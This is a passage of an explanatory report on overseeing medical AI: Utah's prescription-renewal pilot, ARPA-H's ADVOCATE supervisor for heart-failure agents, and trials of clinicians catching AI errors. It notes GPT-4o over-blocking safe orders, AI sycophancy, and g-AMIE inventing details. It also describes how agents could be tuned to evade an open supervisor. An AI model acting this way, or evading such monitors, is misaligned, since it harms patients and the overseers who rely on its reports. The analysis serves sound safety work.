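### What a sample would catch

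Sampling makes rare faults harder to find. If a fault affects a share *f* of renewals and physicians review a random share *r*, they will catch the first case after 1/(*fr*) renewals on average. For a fault in one renewal per 1,000, the results are:

| Review | Average renewals before the first catch | Faulty renewals issued by then |
|---|---|---|
| All, before issue | 1,000 | 0 |
| All, after issue | 1,000 | 1 |
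| 10 percent sample | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 percent sample | 20,000 | 20 |

These are averages, and the actual numbers could differ greatly by chance. With a 10 percent sample, it would take about 30,000 renewals to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case. If physicians recognised only half of the faults they reviewed, all the averages would double.

Sampling works better for common faults. With a 10 percent sample, physicians would catch a fault that affected one renewal in 20 after about 200 renewals on average. The monthly reviews could show that the software had become much worse, for example after a bad update, but they would be poor at finding a rare, dangerous drug interaction. Pharmacists and patients might report such a problem sooner. But patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when the prescription is right, so people might not connect an injury to a faulty renewal.

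Physicians could make better use of the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs. If 50 of 1,000 monthly renewals were for blood thinners, physicians could review all 50 and another 50 from the rest. Evaluators could also test the software on invented patients, each with a known hazard such as new kidney disease, and count how many hazards it missed. This would reveal rare faults faster than waiting for them to occur in real patients, but only for hazards the evaluators thought to include.

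### The call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need to change or a new side effect or drug interaction may have appeared.

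The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They said the state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot. They also reminded the Board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the data.

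The state's reply is convincing for phase 1, because stopping the pilot then would have ended the data collection while removing little risk. It is much less convincing for the later phases, when the software would issue renewals without a physician's approval.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on those later phases in its letter of 25 June. It urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, and that evaluators should also test whether the software misses important problems or wrongly denies renewals. Wrongful denials can also harm patients by leaving them without a drug.

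The case for the pilot rests on the harm done when patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, which kills 125,000 Americans each year according to an estimate the state cites. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, which include cost as well as a lack of refills, so faster renewals could prevent only part of the harm. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions as a reason to bring patients in for a check-up, so faster renewals could also lead to fewer check-ups. At its three-month update, the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

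### Missing medical records

Critics also objected that the software doesn't have the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a doctor's record may also include falling kidney function, low blood pressure or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a video appointment, require it only to offer these, or leave the pilot unchanged. The Office chose the second. On a patient's first or second visit to the platform, Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or booking a free appointment. If the patient declined, Doctronic would note the reason.

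The Office argued that conventional renewals often rely on incomplete information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1 percent of Utah adults. But the Office conceded that a pharmacist who meets the patient has information that a text conversation doesn't provide, and that a full record matters most for the long-term conditions in this pilot.

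The Office also argued, less convincingly, that requiring records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and the same memorandum called for current laboratory results before patients could receive them. The list also included chlorthalidone, a diuretic, for which the memorandum called for a blood test around the first refill.

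The Office's proposals for specific drugs address this gap more directly. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and a "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. These rules would put the most supervision where an error could be hardest to reverse, but the screening would still depend on accurate answers.

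### Who answers for an error

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even if that physician never looks at the case. According to the state's FAQ, licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But under the agreement, the state won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance.

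Doctronic's terms of service originally denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office called on the company to remove the malpractice clause and lift the damages limit for renewals. The state's slides for the Board list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

### Regulatory sandboxes and the FDA

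Utah could waive its own rules because it has a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets a regulator relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. The state legislature created the Office in 2024 to run the sandbox. Each agreement covers one product, lasts up to 12 months with two possible extensions, and can end at any time. The main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rules should change. Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

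A state can't waive federal law, and the FDA's role remains unclear. In January, the agency declined to comment to Politico because it considered the matter outside its authority. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states or later require the software to comply with federal rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Even if the FDA doesn't intervene, the software could still be a medical device under federal law.

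Utah also allows AI to write some new prescriptions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering them for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly and, after that, at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month. This time the company met the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the Board oversees the reviews.

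Even if the first 100 cases contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3 percent. That rate is easier to accept for an acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, than for a blood thinner.

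## An AI supervisor for AI that treats heart failure

In Utah, physicians still check the prescribing software's work. ADVOCATE, a programme run by the US government's medical research funding agency ARPA-H (Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health), plans to give most of this kind of checking to a second AI system. ARPA-H is paying three companies to build AI agents that can adjust heart medication by themselves, and Stanford University to build the AI system that supervises them. It announced the awards in September 2026, so the programme has plans and targets but no results yet.

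In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. Atman Health (2026), one of the three companies, explains that doctors treat it with four classes of drug. They introduce and increase these over several months, while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values. A single wrong adjustment can injure the kidneys, disturb the heart's rhythm or raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. Few patients get the full benefit of treatment. In major registries, only about 1 percent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. Nearly half of US counties have no practising cardiologist.

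### The six teams

ADVOCATE has three parts: the agents, the supervisor, and health systems that test both.

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | An agent that makes clinical decisions by explicit rules |
| Tempus AI | An agent that extends the company's existing patient app |
| UpDoc | An agent whose proposed actions must all pass clinician-written rules |
| Stanford University | The supervisor |
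| Duke University | Testing at five health systems and at rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Testing across 21 medical centres |

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), a call for proposals, describes an AI agent that a doctor would prescribe to a patient. The agent would talk to the patient, read their medical record and wearable data, and take the kinds of action the health system has approved in advance, including changing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wants agents that can do "everything a clinician can do over the phone".

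In February, ARPA-H limited the agents to heart failure and made a high degree of automation a main criterion for choosing teams, as Apadula explains in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*. Warraich said one reason for choosing a single disease is that the FDA can't authorise an "AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure.

The three companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by around September 2028. ARPA-H has scheduled the large trials after that, in the last 15 months of the 39-month programme, so the applications will probably rest on smaller studies. Atman, for example, plans to run its software at a single centre in shadow mode, where it will make recommendations but nobody will act on them.

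### Whether the supervisor acts in time

The supervisor in ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme can check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. Under the solicitation, the supervisor decides "whether outputs or actions can safely proceed" or should go to a clinician. It must also prevent errors in real time and switch a failing agent to a "safe mode". ARPA-H amended the solicitation twice, but the changes listed in BidPulsar's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* don't include this passage. The programme's web page, *ADVOCATE*, describes an "overseer" that monitors agents after deployment, which here means after an agent has started treating patients, not after it has taken each action.

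ARPA-H therefore wants one system to serve as both a pre-execution gate and a run-time monitor, and to supply regulators with safety data. The solicitation is less clear about what happens when the supervisor is slow or offline. If the agent could go ahead without an answer, patients would lose the protection without anybody noticing. A dose increase can usually wait a few hours, so it would be safer to block any increase the supervisor hasn't approved.

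Keeping every patient on their current doses in safe mode is reasonable when a proposed change is optional. But a patient whose kidneys are failing may need a lower dose the same day, so safe mode would also have to alert a clinician. The solicitation does require the supervisor to assess the risks of both acting and not acting.

ARPA-H says it wants to move beyond the current practice of clinicians approving AI outputs before treatment. Health systems would still set limits and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. Physicians' groups insist that doctors remain central to overseeing medical AI, according to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*.

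Warraich expects the supervisor to be the hardest part of the project, according to BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026). One difficulty is that the agents may keep learning after deployment, so a supervisor that passed its tests with last month's agent could face different mistakes this month.

### Stanford's three stages

Stanford plans a pipeline that filters outliers, then applies rules, and finally has an auditing agent research the case, using more computing power at each stage. ARPA-H describes this design in a single sentence, so this example is hypothetical. A patient takes 25 milligrams a day of spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise potassium, and the AI treating the patient proposes an increase to 50.

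The outlier filter flags anything far from the usual pattern, such as a dose of 500 milligrams or a patient very different from those in the agent's tests. This stage can be fast and use little compute because it may need only a few numbers. A dose of 50 milligrams is common, so the proposal passes.

The second stage applies fixed rules. One rule might block an increase in spironolactone if the patient's potassium is above 5.0 millimoles per litre. Suppose the patient's last reading was 4.6. The proposal then passes this stage too.

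The auditing agent then searches the medical record and published guidance. It finds that the patient started trimethoprim, an antibiotic, two days ago. Trimethoprim can also raise potassium, and taking the two drugs together can be dangerous. The last potassium test was three weeks ago, before the patient started the antibiotic. The supervisor would hold the increase and send the case to a clinician.

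Stanford's system is also supposed to give a separate reason for each claim it makes. Here, the clinician could check the date of the potassium test and the antibiotic prescription individually, which is easier than judging a general statement that the increase is unsafe. But these reasons help only if somebody reads them, and a clinician may never look at the explanation for a change that the supervisor wrongly approves.

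The main uncertainty in this design is which cases will reach the auditing agent. If the first two stages send it only suspicious cases, it might never review the spironolactone increase, because the dose and potassium reading look normal. Suppose the first two stages stop or pass on 80 percent of errors, and the supervisor catches 95 percent of those. The supervisor would then catch 76 percent of all errors, and even a perfect auditing agent could not raise that above 80 percent.

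Auditing every case would avoid this problem but cost more and take longer. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in less than one second by the end of the second year, while an agent that searches records and guidance may well need minutes. A dose change can wait that long. But if a patient reports chest pain, the supervisor would have to rely on its faster stages to avoid delaying emergency advice.

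### UpDoc's rule check

UpDoc's design puts a check inside the agent. A language model holds the conversation, and software checks every proposed action against a separate set of rules, written by clinicians, before carrying it out. The language model can propose a dose but has no authority to change one.

UpDoc already sells an insulin app with a similar separation. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose while the language model talks to the patient. The FDA summary of the app describes separate conversation and clinical services, with a treatment plan set by the patient's own clinician. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. This is a useful precedent for the design, but adjusting insulin is simpler than managing four classes of heart drug with different side effects.

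Atman says its rule-based engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles, which set out how to adjust doses step by step. Its language model interprets records and talks to patients but doesn't make the clinical decisions. Fixed rules make it much easier to find out what the system checked and why, and whether it gives the same answer every time. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of the company, argues that a physician must be able to do this.

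A rule check that works correctly can still approve a harmful action if the language model gives it the wrong facts. Suppose a patient tells the agent, "I nearly passed out this morning", and the language model records only that they feel tired. A rule against raising the dose of a blood pressure drug after a near-faint won't apply, so the increase will go ahead.

Stanford's auditor could in principle catch this error by reading the original conversation. It could also catch dangers that no rule mentions, such as an unusual combination of drugs. UpDoc's rules would be more predictable, since a persuasive explanation from the language model can't change them. The two checks therefore complement each other. ARPA-H also wants Stanford's supervisor to work for other diseases, but each new disease would need its own rules and tests.

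### What performance ARPA-H requires

The solicitation sets these targets for the supervisor at the end of the first and second years:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the agent is accurate | over 85% | over 95% |
| Recognising good treatment recommendations | over 85% | over 95% |
| Judging the uncertainty of the agent's conclusions | over 85% | over 95% |
| Judging urgency and the risk of an intervention | over 90% | over 97% |
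| Response time | under 3 seconds | under 1 second |

The agents themselves must make serious errors less than 5 percent of the time in the first year and less than 3 percent in the second. These limits apply to tests before the large trials, and a health system could demand better performance before it lets an agent treat patients.

The supervisor's targets have a serious weakness because they don't set separate limits for missed hazards and false alarms. If an agent makes serious errors in 3 percent of its actions, a supervisor that approves everything will be right 97 percent of the time and exceed a 95 percent accuracy target without catching a single error. ARPA-H's evaluators can avoid this by separately testing how many unsafe actions the supervisor catches and how many safe ones it approves.

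Suppose the supervisor scores 95 percent on both measures, and the agent takes 10,000 actions, 300 of them seriously wrong. The supervisor would catch 285 of these errors, and the other 15 would reach patients. The supervisor would also flag 485 safe actions, so clinicians would have to review 770 cases, of which about 37 percent would be real errors. That is far less work than reviewing all 10,000.

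Language models can avoid missing hazards by being overcautious. When GPT-4o judged hospital robot orders alone, it blocked almost half of the safe ones. A supervisor that sent half of all correct dose changes to clinicians would save them much less time. The dangers of a robot order are also often easier to recognise than those of a dose change that depends on a patient's kidney function and other drugs.

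### Errors that both systems make

A supervisor helps most when its mistakes differ from the agent's. If the agent errs in 1 percent of cases and the supervisor independently misses 10 percent of errors, an error gets through in only 0.1 percent of cases. But if both make the same mistake, the supervisor will approve the agent's error.

Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *s* the share of those errors that the supervisor shares and always misses, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The share of cases in which an error gets through is:

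*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

With *e* at 1 percent and *m* at 10 percent, the results are:

| Share of the agent's errors that both systems make | Errors that get through | Per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 10 |
| 10 percent | 0.19% | 19 |
| 50 percent | 0.55% | 55 |
| All | 1.00% | 100 |

When the two systems share half of the errors, more than five times as many get through as when they share none. Making the supervisor better at catching the unshared errors then helps very little. If it missed only 1 percent of them instead of 10 percent, the number of errors that get through would fall from 55 to about 51 per 10,000 cases.

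In ADVOCATE, the agent and the supervisor could easily make the same errors. ARPA-H ruled out proposals to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, from scratch, so the teams will adapt existing models. Only a few companies make the best ones. UpDoc is working with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*. If Stanford also used an OpenAI model, the agent and the supervisor could have the same gaps in medical knowledge.

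ARPA-H recognises part of this problem and requires teams to develop and train the supervisor independently of the agents, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to agree too readily. But if the supervisor and agents share a foundation model, separate training may not remove errors that were already in it. ARPA-H also wants the teams to integrate their systems closely and improve both with feedback from clinicians, which could make the systems' judgements more alike over time.

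The systems could also make the same errors because they use the same information. If the antibiotic prescription never reached the patient's record, neither the agent nor the supervisor would have any reason to flag the spironolactone increase. A supervisor that relied on the agent's summary of the record would also miss whatever the agent had left out. ARPA-H's second-year target is for summaries to retain more than 85 percent of the claims in a record, so a summary could omit almost 15 percent and still pass.

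### Reducing shared errors

The most direct remedy is to build the supervisor on a different foundation model. Suppose this lowers the shared errors from 50 to 20 percent of the total, but the second model is weaker and misses 20 percent of the rest. By the same formula, an error would get through in 0.36 percent of cases instead of 0.55 percent, so the weaker supervisor would be safer because it makes different mistakes. But the health system would have to pay for and maintain a second model, and the two models may still share errors if they learned from similar medical texts.

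The supervisor should also get its facts from the original sources, not from the agent's summary. It could read potassium results directly from the laboratory system and check pharmacy records for new prescriptions. This takes more computing and more work to connect hospital systems, but it would catch facts that the agent lost or changed. The records themselves may be missing facts, so for some drugs the supervisor might require a new blood test or a direct question to the patient.

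A separate group of clinicians could write the supervisor's rules. The check would still fail if both groups overlooked the same danger, but this is less likely than when one group writes both sets of rules. However, clinicians' time is expensive, and two groups may reasonably disagree about treatment. Each disagreement could produce a false alarm that another clinician has to resolve.

None of these measures shows how many errors remain. Evaluators can estimate this by planting test cases with known mistakes. If the supervisor catches all of 300 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below about 1 percent. But invented errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own, so evaluators should also collect the agent's real mistakes during testing and check how many the supervisor approves. In a live system, they would need to keep planted prescriptions from reaching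 a pharmacy.

Human audits can find errors that nobody thought to plant. Clinicians who checked a random 1,000 of the actions that the supervisor approved would expect to find about one error if the two systems failed independently, and five or six if the systems shared half of their errors. At five minutes per action, the audit would take about 83 hours. Clinicians miss errors too, so an audit that found none would be only partly reassuring.

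The supervisor may also become less independent if companies can test their agents against it. The solicitation states a strong preference for an open-source supervisor, though Warraich said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that this would be "really nice" but not mandatory. Publishing the software would let outside researchers find its faults. It would also let a company adjust its agent until the supervisor no longer flagged it, even if the agent still made mistakes. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping some test cases and rules private.

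### Testing at Duke and Kaiser Permanente

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as an outside evaluator. The solicitation schedules the first tests for month 9, using invented patient data, and a second round for month 21. In the second round, people will interact with the agents, and evaluators will compare the agents with cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop weak teams after each round. But it has chosen only one team, Stanford's, to build the supervisor, so the programme has no replacement if that system fails.

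Duke and Kaiser Permanente will test the systems in clinical care. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, organisations proposing to run these tests couldn't also propose to build an agent or the supervisor. This rule removes a conflict of interest.

Duke leads a consortium of five health systems that have large rural populations and use two electronic record systems. The consortium will evaluate both the agents and their supervisors, according to DCRI, the Duke research institute running the work. The variety among sites matters because a supervisor that works well with one hospital's detailed records may miss errors at a rural clinic where patients have fewer blood tests.

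Kaiser Permanente plans to start with existing records and then use the agents in patient care under cardiologists' oversight. After a pilot, it will run a randomised trial with about 2,500 patients. Half of the patients and their physicians will get help from an agent when making treatment decisions, and the other patients will receive routine care.

This trial should show whether agents improve care when physicians are involved. But as Kaiser describes it, the trial won't test an agent that works without a physician, and comparing the two groups won't show how much the supervisor contributes. Heart failure itself often sends patients to hospital, so a few extra admissions caused by wrong doses could be hard to detect.

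The trial could still provide good evidence about the supervisor if researchers examined individual decisions. Suppose each of the 1,250 patients in the agent group had ten medication decisions, and the agent erred in 1 percent of them, making 125 errors. If the supervisor missed 10 percent of these, independently of the agent, about 13 errors would get through. If it made the same mistake as the agent in half of the 125 cases and missed 10 percent of the rest, about 69 would get through. Researchers could distinguish these cases by having clinicians review a random sample of decisions without knowing what the supervisor had decided.

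## How well clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes

Utah's prescription pilot and the ADVOCATE heart-failure programme both rely on clinicians to decide the doubtful cases. This works only if clinicians usually reject the wrong recommendations they see. Researchers can test this by measuring the share of the AI's errors that clinicians catch and the share of its correct answers that they wrongly reject. Agreement rates like Utah's don't measure either of these.

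### Deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test is to plant errors in the AI system's output and see whether clinicians catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references.

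Half of the physicians saw error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

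The trial shows that physicians do much worse with flawed advice than with good advice. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse they do with flawed advice than on their own. Some physicians would have misdiagnosed a case by themselves, and good advice would have corrected them. They add to the 14-point difference even if the flawed advice had no effect on them.

Some evidence suggests that wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline. *Black Box Warning* cites a non-experimental study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, the patient received unnecessary drugs.

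Experience gives clinicians some protection against an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with good suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
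|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. These rates may not apply to everyday practice, because the AI product was imaginary and was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### Mistakes the AI makes by itself

Errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to notice than the natural errors an AI system makes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of natural errors with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether the citations supported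 CORA's answer and could then change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The citations seemed to affect whether physicians caught CORA's mistakes. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the convincing ones may have come with harder questions. Still, wrong answers with plausible sources seem the hardest to catch. Stanford's plan to have its supervisor give a reason for each claim could run into the same problem.

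Pathologists did much better in a trial of AI for lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. That is 0.2 percent of all observations, but one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. The overall rate was low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, so the rate would rise quickly if the AI became less accurate, for example after a hospital changed its scanner.

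### A workflow designed for review

In these experiments, the physician and the AI worked on the same case with the same information. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead studies g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews the patient by text. A physician reviews the case later and decides what to tell the patient.

During the interview, g-AMIE is not allowed to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. It first collects the patient's history, then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and finally asks the patient to confirm a summary. A separate guardrail agent, which also uses a language model, screens every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, trying up to three times. When one patient asked whether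 the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

The system then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. The physician reviews them in a "clinician cockpit", a screen that also shows the interview transcript. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. This design combines prior approval with a run-time monitor, the guardrail agent, which keeps advice from reaching the patient before the physician approves it.

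Including the transcript is a good choice because the note can be wrong. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found the reasoning consistent.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the workflow with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

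| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Physicians spent about 40 percent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full text consultation. This comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from human interviewers, probably because its notes were longer. They found reviewing mentally demanding.

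The reviewers' edits did not improve the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93 percent of scenarios, including 22 percent in which they reduced it. Independent raters approved of the final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. But the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, so they seem to have been better at checking facts against the transcript than at improving the diagnosis.

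The patients were all actors with prepared answers. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and arrive with several problems at once. Nobody planted errors, so the study doesn't show what share of errors clinicians catch. The comparison may also be unfair to the human interviewers, who had no training in this unusual way of working. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

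The main practical advantage of this workflow is that the physician doesn't have to be available during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues contrast it with Mo, a chat service from the company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every AI reply within 15 minutes.

### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

A reviewer who can catch an error today may lose that ability after a year of working with AI. Bainbridge predicted that operators who mostly monitor a machine would lose their manual skill. Researchers can measure this in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

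*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen and switched on or off automatically depending on the date. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

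Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study can't show that AI caused this fall because it had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months. Other changes in those months could also have caused it. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and their reasons for the examination differed. The researchers could adjust for differences they had recorded, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come.

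The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons not to blame AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, but they were too rare for this to be very reassuring.

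In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

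A larger study has since looked for the effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

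| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that range, so a loss of that size seems unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. But this study also lacked a comparison group. It used a different AI system, which did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

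Together, the two studies leave skill loss plausible but unproven. It may depend on how long doctors use the AI and how much they rely on it. It also matters more for physicians who only approve AI drafts than for those who get regular practice by interviewing patients every day.

### What improves human review

The best-supported safeguard is showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with planted errors, in which 72 physicians with AI training used ChatGPT-5.1. All of them saw flawed advice in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

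The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped, and the display may help less in practice. The ratings came from three language models of different families, which could easily detect an error that a researcher had inserted. If ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make it too, and the light could still be green. A hospital should therefore test the display on errors that the AI has actually made.

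Explanations are less reliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Training also has limits, since the physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it.

Many researchers recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This gives them something to compare with the advice and gives the hospital a record of what they would have done alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first prevented further losses. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, physicians did better with AI than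 with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This result supports using AI but doesn't establish that physicians should answer first.

Planted test cases can measure how many errors a human reviewer misses, as they can for an AI supervisor. The trials in Pakistan show that this can be done, but they don't show that regular test cases keep reviewers alert.

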